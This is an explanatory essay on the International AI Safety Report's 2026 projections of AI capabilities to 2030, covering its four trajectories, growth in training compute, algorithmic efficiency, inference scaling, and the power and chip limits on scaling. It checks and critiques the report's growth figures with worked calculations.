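# How the International AI Safety Report projects AI capabilities to 2030

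## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what does it say about AI in 2030?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as holding a conversation, writing software and producing images. It grew out of an international summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. Most of it concerns risks from AI and ways of managing them, but about a dozen pages consider how capable AI systems could be by 2030, a question that much of the rest depends on. It describes four possible paths, ranging from no progress beyond roughly the 2025 level to systems that equal or surpass people at cognitive work, and does not rank them by likelihood.

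### Who writes the report

The report's mandate dates from the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries represented there, including China and the United States, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's founding statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limits the report to summarising existing research, with no new material and no recommendations on policy or regulation.

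Both limits show in the outlook to 2030. Nearly all its numbers come from a handful of outside sources, so it can only be as good as they are. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to giving advice when it says that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can cope with rapid changes in the rate of progress, and that gaps in the evidence make contingency planning across several scenarios essential.

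More than 100 experts contributed to the report. A team of more than 30 wrote the text under Bengio, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers (including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan), and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies could comment on projections of their own progress. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. The reference list marks with an asterisk any paper published by an AI company or written mostly by company authors.

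Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the panel for the 2026 edition. The United States is not among those countries, though it took part in the Bletchley summit and its companies develop most frontier models.

The panel gives only technical feedback. The rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. If the panel could not agree, the Chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio and colleagues say that for the 2026 edition, the independent writing team, under the Chair, had full discretion over the content.

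The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term home for it. So "independent" here means that the writers control the text, not that 100 experts approved each sentence. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text need not represent the views of any contributor, any supporting government, or the Chair.

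The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, a normal cut-off for a document of its size. But one of its main measures of progress, the length of software task that AI systems can complete, has been doubling about every seven months. By December 2026, the report's newest evidence was a year old, which is enough time for about 1.7 doublings at that rate.

### The outlook and the four paths

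The outlook sits in section 1.3, "Capabilities by 2030", between the account of what AI can do now and the chapter on risks. A technical supplement at the end of the section covers scaling laws, data, power, chips and two hard benchmarks. Since the writers may only synthesise, they put the outlook together from parts:

- The four paths come from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper that came out on the same day as the report.
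- The forecasts come mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts and from people with a good record at forecasting.
- Most of the figures on the growth of inputs come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, chips and spending.
- The data on task length come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

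These suppliers have ties to the report. Anson Ho of Epoch AI belongs to the writing group. The OECD nominates a panel member, and Hobbs and colleagues thank Clare and Prunkl for their input and Bengio for his contribution as an outside expert. The working paper and the report both call all four paths plausible, but given these ties, their agreement is closer to a single judgement than to two independent ones. The working paper's judgement is also that of Hobbs and colleagues, since OECD working papers do not represent the organisation's official views.

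The four paths, in the order in which the report presents them:

1. **Progress stalls:** capabilities stay about where they were in 2025, so that AI systems in 2030 quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but still make things up and need a lot of human support.
2. **Progress slows:** gains continue in smaller steps, and AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants that can operate a computer and handle longer tasks if a person scopes the work clearly.
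3. **Progress continues:** the fast pace of recent years holds, and AI systems in 2030 resemble expert collaborators who can carry out many professional tasks in digital environments that might take a human a month.
4. **Progress accelerates:** AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and by 2030 they match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own.

Bengio and colleagues report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". In the executive summary, they combine the first two trajectories and say that progress could "slow or plateau", continue, or accelerate. Many readers will have seen only this three-way version. Neither version implies that the paths are equally likely. Calling a path "plausible" means that the evidence does not rule it out, but leaves its probability open.

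### Compute, efficiency and scaling laws

The paths differ largely in how fast three inputs keep growing and how much each improves AI capabilities. The International AI Safety Report names these inputs as computing power, algorithms and data (the text, images and machine-generated examples a model learns from).

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers with decimal places. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. To get a feel for that number, take a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Alone it would need about 3,200 years. A hundred thousand such chips would need twelve days if they never sat idle, and since real chips do sit idle for part of the time, a real run takes weeks or months.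 (Confusingly, people also use "compute" for the chips themselves and for their speed. Training compute is a total, like the distance a car has driven and unlike its speed.)

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that is three times as efficient needs a third of the compute for the same result. The report gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

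Compute and efficiency multiply, and the product has a name, *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Suppose that a developer used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in the base year. Some years later it uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with methods that are three times as efficient. The new model should perform like one trained with twelve times the original compute under the old methods, so its effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues give growth rates for the two factors separately and have no glossary entry for the product. The product still matters because faster progress in algorithms can offset a slowdown in chips, and vice versa. However, some new methods bring abilities that the old ones lacked altogether, which an efficiency multiplier doesn't capture well.

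*Inference scaling* improves a trained model's answers by letting it use more compute during inference, when it is answering a question or doing a task. The report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once picks a sugar cube and then rationalizes that answer. A reasoning system, which produces intermediate steps before it answers, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean.

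The second answer costs more each time somebody asks, whereas a developer pays for a training run once. The same model can also do better on a larger budget, so its abilities are not fixed when training ends. The gains are not automatic, though. Bengio and colleagues note that reasoning systems sometimes produce long chains of repetitive or irrelevant steps, and that the evidence for large gains comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer.

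A *scaling law* ties several of these quantities together. It is an empirical regularity linking a model's size, its data and its training compute to its measured prediction error, which is how far off the model is when it guesses, for instance, the next word of a text. In the simplest form the error L falls as a power of training compute C:

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to past results. In a made-up case where every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a tenth (b is about 0.046), a model with an error of 2.00 at 10²⁴ FLOP would have an error of 1.80 at 10²⁵ and 1.62 at 10²⁶. Developers and investors have been willing to stake large sums on this improvement because it is steady and predictable. It is also expensive, since each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the error by slightly less (0.20, then 0.18).

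Bengio and colleagues write that such patterns have held across a millionfold range of model sizes. This is an impressive regularity, but researchers fitted the curve to existing models, and it may bend at a scale that nobody has tried. Hobbs and colleagues similarly write that theoretical explanations of why scaling works justify some confidence but do not guarantee that further scaling will bring practically useful gains.

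Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of what users care about. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. Particular skills can also appear suddenly while the average error falls smoothly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. So even if a scaling law held perfectly until 2030, it would not settle what AI systems could do by then, and that uncertainty accounts for a fair amount of the difference between the four paths.

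### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Statements about AI in 2030 come in different kinds, and the report contains at least three.

A scenario describes a possible future. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that scenarios help policymakers find a course of action that works under a range of conditions, and that they are not predictions. The four paths are scenarios in this sense, and Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

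A projection extends a trend under stated assumptions. The report's best-known projection uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For the most capable systems covered in the report, the time horizon in software was a little over two hours at 50% success but only about 25 minutes at 80%. The *doubling time* is the number of months in which the time horizon doubles, roughly seven according to the report. From a starting point of 30 minutes, that gives one hour after seven months, two hours after fourteen and eight hours after twenty-eight. These figures assume that the trend continues, which is uncertain.

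A forecast estimates how likely an outcome is. For example, experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI models would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems.

Forecasts, projections and scenarios can fail in different ways. We can score forecasters once the results are known, if they have made enough forecasts. A projection fails when the trend breaks, but the person who made it never claimed the trend would hold. Four scenarios that range from a standstill to human-level machines are very hard to refute, because almost any outcome matches one of them or falls between two.

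The International AI Safety Report does not always distinguish between "forecast" and "projection". The summary at the start of section 1.3 uses the phrase "Forecasts suggest" to introduce a figure for how much training compute could grow by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Because the figure has no probability attached, it is a projection, combined with a claim that this growth is physically possible.

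## How does the report project compute, algorithms and inference?

That figure is a 125-fold rise in the compute used for the largest training runs, and Bengio and colleagues give no source for it. In the main text they write that training compute has grown about fivefold a year and that, if the trend held until 2030, developers could train their largest models with roughly 3,000 times today's compute. Both figures follow from fivefold annual growth, but the first covers three years (5³ = 125) and the second covers five (5⁵ = 3,125). Bengio and colleagues don't explain why the periods differ when both end in 2030.

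Most of the numbers in the outlook come from this kind of compounding, which raises an annual growth factor to the power of the number of years. The method is easy to check but very sensitive to its inputs. For example, two more years of fivefold annual growth multiply the result by 25.

### Training compute

For the fivefold rate, Bengio and colleagues cite two Epoch AI publications, one of which has a range in its title, "4-5x per Year".

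These are estimates, because developers often keep the numbers to themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute went into GPT-5, for example. An outsider who knows something about the hardware can multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the length of the run and by the share of time for which they were busy. An outsider who knows something about the model can use a rule of thumb:

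training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the 10²⁶ that the largest runs have probably passed.

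Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Extending that trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Most of the growth came from running more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer runs and faster chips. Runs may not get much longer, since a developer who trains for too long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Future growth therefore depends mainly on chips, and whether developers can get enough chips and power is a separate question.

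The same study projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, or about 10²⁹ FLOP. Four to the fifth power is 1,024, so this looks like five years of fourfold annual growth, the low end of the range. Rounding the rate up to five triples the result, which accounts for the gap between Epoch AI's 1,000 and the report's 3,000.

The 125-fold figure is harder to explain. Bengio and colleagues don't show how they calculated it. They may have counted from 2027, or shortened the period out of caution about energy and chips, but both explanations are guesses.

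We can, however, check the three numbers against a fourth. According to the report's technical supplement, existing growth rates imply 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs and colleagues, reprints the Epoch AI chart behind this number, with a note that it assumes fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023. At that rate, compute would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's level after about 6.6 years, in late 2029.

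If 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute is about 10²⁹ FLOP, GPT-4 took about 10²⁵. The largest training runs of 2025 used a little over 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-4, so reaching 10²⁹ would take a further 1,000-fold increase. A 3,000-fold increase from 2025 would reach about 30,000 times GPT-4, and a 125-fold increase only 1,250 times. These are rough orders of magnitude, but 1,000 is probably the best single number for the trend. Unfortunately, the 125-fold figure fits worst, and it is the one in the report's summary, which most people will see first.

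These figures describe the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best products. GPT-5, for example, did not come from one of the largest runs. The trend could hold for the largest models while many of the systems people use fall well below it.

### Training data

Bengio and colleagues say training datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year, a figure they take from a study of whether developers will run out of human-written text. Epoch AI gives 2.7 for language models, and Hobbs and colleagues, also using Epoch AI's data, give 2.6 for frontier models since 2010. At 2.5 times a year, datasets would grow by a factor of 98 in five years.

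Training compute already includes data, as the D in the rule of thumb, so multiplying data growth into the projection as a further source of progress would count it twice. If compute grows fivefold a year and data 2.5-fold, the number of parameters can double each year. Over five years, data grows about 98-fold and parameters 32-fold, and their product is the same 3,125-fold growth in compute as before.

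The published averages don't quite match this rule of thumb. Hobbs and colleagues report that parameters grew 2.4-fold a year. Combined with 2.6-fold growth in data, this implies that compute grew about 6.2-fold a year, but they report that it "more than quadrupled". One reason may be that some newer models use only part of their parameters on each token, so the rule of thumb overstates their compute. The averages may also cover different sets of models.

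The amount of human-written text is becoming a worse guide to how much data a model learns from. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers. The developers then used compute to generate trillions of tokens of the model's own attempts at these problems, and trained the model on those.

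### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how much compute new methods need to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They found that by 2019 a developer could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months (about 1.7-fold a year). They also observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply, which is the idea behind effective compute.

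The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose which old result to match. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), showed that Hernandez and Brown's estimated pace of progress might vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or difficult. Early models can reach an easy target quickly just by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little.

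The report's rate of two to six times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They avoided having to choose a single target by fitting one equation to many models at once. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, and let both become more valuable with each calendar year:

L = A / Nₑᵅ + B / Dₑᵝ

Nₑ = N × exp(g₁ × years), Dₑ = D × exp(g₂ × years)

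L is the model's error in predicting the next token. Nₑ and Dₑ are the "effective" model size and the "effective" amount of data, and A, B, α, β, g₁ and g₂ are constants that the researchers fit. If two models have the same size and the same amount of training text, but one appeared three years later and makes smaller errors, the equation represents the newer one as a bigger model with more data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rates add up, and effective compute grows at g₁ + g₂ even without more chips.

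Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had enough information to use. All had scores on standard collections of text from Wikipedia or newspapers. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by hiding one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Bengio and colleagues round the gain to 3 and the range to 2–6.

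The range would be much wider if it also reflected doubt about the equation. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the central estimate hardly moved (7.8 months), but the interval stretched from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or between 1.6-fold and 256-fold a year. I doubt anybody believes the top of that range, but the data are weak evidence against high rates, so "two to six" sounds more settled than it is.

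The study has other limits that matter for 2030. Newer models in the data also tend to be bigger, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from better methods rather than scale. The study also cannot distinguish better training text from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out everything developers do afterwards, including training models to reason step by step. Bengio and colleagues illustrate efficiency with GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5, but a good part of that lead probably came from those later stages, which their growth rate does not cover.

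The International AI Safety Report also calls the rate of efficiency improvement a "2–6x performance gain" at one point. This is misleading because a threefold gain in efficiency does not make a model three times as good.

The compounding is wrong here too. The International AI Safety Report states that at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But the upper bound is sixfold a year, which compounds to a factor of 1,296 over four years. A factor of 10 to 100 requires an annual gain of between 1.8 and 3.2 times, which is the lower half of the report's range. Either the sentence mislabels ordinary progress as the upper bound, or the report applies a discount without mentioning it.

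The error matters to a regulator who uses training compute to decide which models deserve attention. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, the report's figure implies that a developer could reproduce it in 2030 with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, 8 × 10²² FLOP would be enough, and many more organisations could afford that.

### A higher estimate from benchmarks

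Ho, Denain and colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025, just too late for the report. They wanted to measure efficiency by what models can do, not just by how well they predict text. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

Most benchmarks are useful only for a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, so a researcher who wants a long trend has to combine many tests. Ho and colleagues did this by placing each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. They fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

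They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

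So the report's upper bound is this study's central estimate, which is itself uncertain. The three Llama families give annual gains of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no good reason to leave it out. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

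One likely reason for the higher number is that the study covers finished products, including everything after pre-training. Some of the sixfold gain may also come from inference scaling. The most capable models in the data include o3 and GPT-5 at their "high" settings, which let the model reason for longer before it answers. F leaves out that extra compute, so the study counts the resulting improvement as better methods.

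The study also allows a rough check on the whole projection. Capability at the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for 0.27 units of that (0.168 × ln 5) and better methods for about 0.30, so each contributes about half and together they roughly match the observed rate. For pre-training alone, the 2024 study attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale.

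### Effective compute by 2030

The International AI Safety Report never multiplies compute by efficiency. The table below does so for the five years from 2025 to 2030, using the report's own rates. The rows use the competing projections for training compute, and the columns use the low, central and high rates for efficiency.

| Growth in training compute by 2030 | Efficiency ×2 a year (32-fold) | Efficiency ×3 a year (243-fold) | Efficiency ×6 a year (7,776-fold) |
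|---|---|---|---|
| 125-fold (the report's summary) | 4,000 | 30,000 | 970,000 |
| 1,000-fold (Epoch AI) | 32,000 | 243,000 | 7.8 million |
| 3,125-fold (the report's main text) | 100,000 | 760,000 | 24 million |

With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute rises between 100,000-fold and 24 million-fold. The highest result is 243 times the lowest, entirely because of uncertainty about algorithms. If the 125-fold figure is also a candidate, the highest result in the table is about 6,000 times the lowest.

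The report's central rates imply that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which is close to the past rate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that effective compute had grown 22-billion-fold since 2014, about a millionfold from physical compute and 22,000-fold from algorithms. That is about 14-fold a year over nine years. They warned, though, that nobody had directly observed the 22,000-fold gain, which was calculated by compounding.

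Capability seems to follow the logarithm of compute, so a 6,000-fold spread in compute becomes a much narrower spread in capability. On the benchmark scale with k at 0.168, a 100,000-fold rise corresponds to about three and a half steps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The central case gives about four steps, the highest about five, and the lowest cell in the table two and a half. This conversion is crude, because it takes a slope from a dozen Llama models and extends it far beyond them. But it suggests that the growth rates alone cannot produce the difference between a standstill and human-level AI. A standstill would require the growth to stop or the slope to flatten.

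### Does efficiency depend on scale?

The table rests on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but this may be false. If it saves more in large training runs than in small ones, there is no single efficiency gain to multiply by.

A new method's efficiency gain over an old one can grow as compute rises, even without further invention. In a hypothetical case, the two methods do equally well at some starting scale, and C is compute as a multiple of that scale. Error falls as C⁻ᵇ under the old method and slightly faster, as C⁻¹·²ᵇ, under the new one. The old method needs C¹·² to match the new one at compute C, so the efficiency gain is C⁰·². That gain is tenfold at 100,000 times the starting scale and a hundredfold at ten billion times. If compute then rises another 3,125-fold, the gain grows another fivefold.

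There is evidence that real methods behave somewhat like this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study, compared modern methods with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time.

At a small scale, around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements in the 2025 study together made training only about eight times as efficient. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined gain could be about 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over the same period. The gains were far larger at the scale of 2023's leading models.

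Most of the algorithmic gains also came from very few sources. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) made up 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller role for the transformer, a sevenfold saving in compute that made up about 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years. If the newer result is right, the smooth rate of "threefold a year" is an average of long periods of little progress and a couple of big jumps. Nobody knows whether another jump will come before 2030, and an average over the past decade doesn't help much in predicting one.

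The older data cannot settle the question of scale-dependence. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the exponents change over time, and these did about as well as the preferred version. In the benchmark study, Ho and colleagues wrote that they lacked the data to test for scale-dependence in detail, so they assumed there was none.

Efficiency may depend on compute in a second way, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Bengio and colleagues note that research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developing new algorithms depends on growing compute, but calls this a key uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues also leave the question open.

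If investment dries up, progress will depend more heavily on algorithms, as Bengio and colleagues write. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and the best methods would not get the large runs in which they help most. Compute growth and efficiency gains would therefore tend to be low together or high together. This makes those two corners of the table more likely than if the factors moved independently, and a combination such as 125-fold compute with sixfold efficiency less likely.

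### Inference scaling

Bengio and colleagues treat inference scaling as a source of progress in addition to training. They illustrate it with a chart from an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who varied how much compute a single model, s1, could use while answering. With more compute, s1 did substantially better on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

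This design is useful because it separates the two kinds of compute. Only thinking time changes, whereas a comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 mixes the effects of training, methods and thinking time. The test is still narrow, because every question on both benchmarks has a known answer. The chart is therefore of little use for judging performance on work that is harder to mark, such as writing a legal argument or planning a research project.

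Developers also train models to make better use of the extra time. They give the model problems with checkable answers, let it try many lines of reasoning, and reward the ones that work. This reasoning training happens before release, so its compute counts as training compute. It used to be a small part of the total, so it could grow much faster than the total for a while.

Hobbs and colleagues, relying on a 2025 analysis by You of Epoch AI, write that compute for reasoning training has been growing tenfold a year and would probably reach a limit in 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which they estimate grows fourfold a year. The note under their chart gives a different basis for the tenfold figure. OpenAI claimed a tenfold increase between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart, equivalent to a thousandfold increase a year, and the chart projects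 that jump forward.

How soon the limit arrives depends on how fast reasoning training grows. Suppose it starts at 1% of total training compute. If it grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it needs five years to catch up. If it grows tenfold every four months, it needs about ten months. A limit in 2026 therefore fits the faster rate, but fits the slower one only if reasoning training already took up a large share of compute in 2025. The evidence is one company's statement about two of its models.

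If the estimate is roughly right, some of the progress of 2024 and 2025 was a one-off. Developers had found a kind of training that took little compute and that they had barely used, and they scaled it up until it took a lot. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities in their benchmark data rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year against 0.35. They connect the faster pace with reasoning models, although the change comes a few months before the first of these, and their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none. Anyone who extends the faster trend to 2030 assumes that developers will find something else to scale once reasoning training can no longer be scaled up so quickly.

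Hobbs and colleagues add that gains from reasoning appear to generalise less well than gains from pre-training. They expect the fastest progress where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics, and slower progress elsewhere unless developers find suitable data for other kinds of reasoning. The growth rates cannot show this difference, because a FLOP spent on mathematics counts the same as any other.

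The International AI Safety Report gives growth rates for compute, efficiency and data, but not for inference scaling. It discusses inference scaling at length, but provides only a chart and the statement that it further improves capabilities.

Epoch AI expects developers to scale training and inference compute at similar rates, around four to five times a year, because each can partly replace the other. On the evidence so far, a developer can use a tenth of the training compute and make up for it with about ten times as much inference. A company that uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it could instead use 10 for training. The better model would then need only 10 units to do work of the same quality, and the total would drop from 101 to 20. Companies can therefore save money by keeping the amounts of training and inference compute fairly close.

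This number can't go straight into the table, since it covers all inference by all users. If a company runs five times as much inference because it has five times as many customers, the answers don't get better. Capability depends instead on the compute used per task, which neither Epoch AI nor Bengio and colleagues project.

The omission could be large. If compute per task only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold by 2030, as much as algorithmic efficiency at the report's low rate. Where inference can replace training one for one, that growth would multiply every figure in the table by 32, except those in the sixfold column, because the benchmark study behind that rate probably already counts some of the longer thinking time.

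## Can power, chips, data and money sustain the growth?

Compute can grow four- or fivefold a year until 2030 only if developers can find enough electricity, chips, data and money. Bengio and colleagues call such growth "technically feasible" until around 2030. For compute, they rely mainly on one 2024 Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and matches fourfold annual growth.

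The analysis examines how much growth the world could physically support, but leaves open whether anyone would pay for it. The chips alone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Four ceilings

A *feasibility ceiling* is the largest training run a given resource would allow by 2030. The researchers calculated a ceiling for each of power, chips, data and latency (unavoidable delays inside a training run). For power and chips, they used the plans of utilities and manufacturers to estimate the total supply in 2030, then estimated the share one developer could devote to one run. They converted this share into FLOP, allowing for better chips and for runs of two to nine months.

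Nearly every input was uncertain, so the researchers gave each one a low, a middle and a high value and drew many random combinations. They also made some inputs move together. For example, if chip production grows fast, power supply probably does too, because companies that buy chips need electricity to run them. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals. An H100 is the Nvidia chip that was standard for training in 2024.

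| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts for one run | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | (no supply figure) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

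A training run has to fit under all four ceilings, so the lowest one, power, sets the limit. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the power range is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exactly what the trend requires. If the distribution is roughly symmetric, there is a roughly even chance that power will fall short, so "likely" seems too optimistic. But the power estimate may be too low, because the researchers assumed that nobody would build more power than utilities and analysts were forecasting in 2024, even for customers with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. Chips are the next-lowest ceiling, with a central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 4.5 times what the trend requires.

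Latency hardly limits growth before 2030. A model trains on batches of data, one after another. Bigger models take longer to process each batch because the calculation passes through more layers in sequence. Bigger batches help only up to a point, so there is a limit to how much training a developer can do in nine months, however many chips it has. But even the low estimate of that limit is 15 times the training compute that the current trend would reach by 2030.

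### Power

To estimate how much power a 2030 training run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed about 27 megawatts.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large as the one that drew 27 megawatts, but it needs less than 5,000 times the power. By 2030 chips should do about four times as many operations per watt. Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers should halve the power needed, and letting the run last three times as long cuts it to a third. Together these savings reduce the power by a factor of 24, to a little under 6 gigawatts (27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24). The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, and an aluminium smelter, among the most power-intensive industrial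 sites, needs up to about 1 gigawatt.

The assumption that training runs will get longer is the weakest of these, since competition gives developers a reason to keep runs short. If the 2030 run takes no longer than Llama's 72 days, it will need about 17 GW, just above the 4–16 GW that Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs that year to need.

No single site is likely to supply the upper part of this range. The biggest cluster of data centres in the United States, in Northern Virginia, has nearly 300 sites that shared about 5 GW in 2024 and might share 10 GW by 2030. The researchers therefore expected the largest single campus to have 1–5 GW. Even with 5 GW, a training run would have to last more than 300 days to match the trend.

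Developers can get around this by spreading a run over several sites. Each site works through its own part of a batch, then all of them exchange their updates to the model and begin the next batch. Data takes about 110 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, so distance alone would still allow 240 million exchanges in a 300-day run. The volume of data is a tighter limit. With one network switch of the 2024 generation, a model with 16 trillion parameters would need about five seconds per exchange, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But extra fibre and switches are cheap compared with the chips, and the researchers expected connections that could support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres, though it hasn't disclosed how far apart they were.

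How much power could one developer assemble this way? The central estimate goes as follows:

1. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring them to about 90 GW by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
3. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one big run, so the run gets about 26%, or 8 GW.

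With 8 GW available and 6 GW needed, the margin is thin. The International AI Safety Report is slightly more optimistic, estimating that the US build-out could support runs "on the scale of 10 GW" and concluding that energy will likely not prevent compute from growing before the end of the decade. But the same paragraph projects that the largest runs will need 4–16 GW, and 10 GW is enough only for the lower half of that range unless the build-out goes faster.

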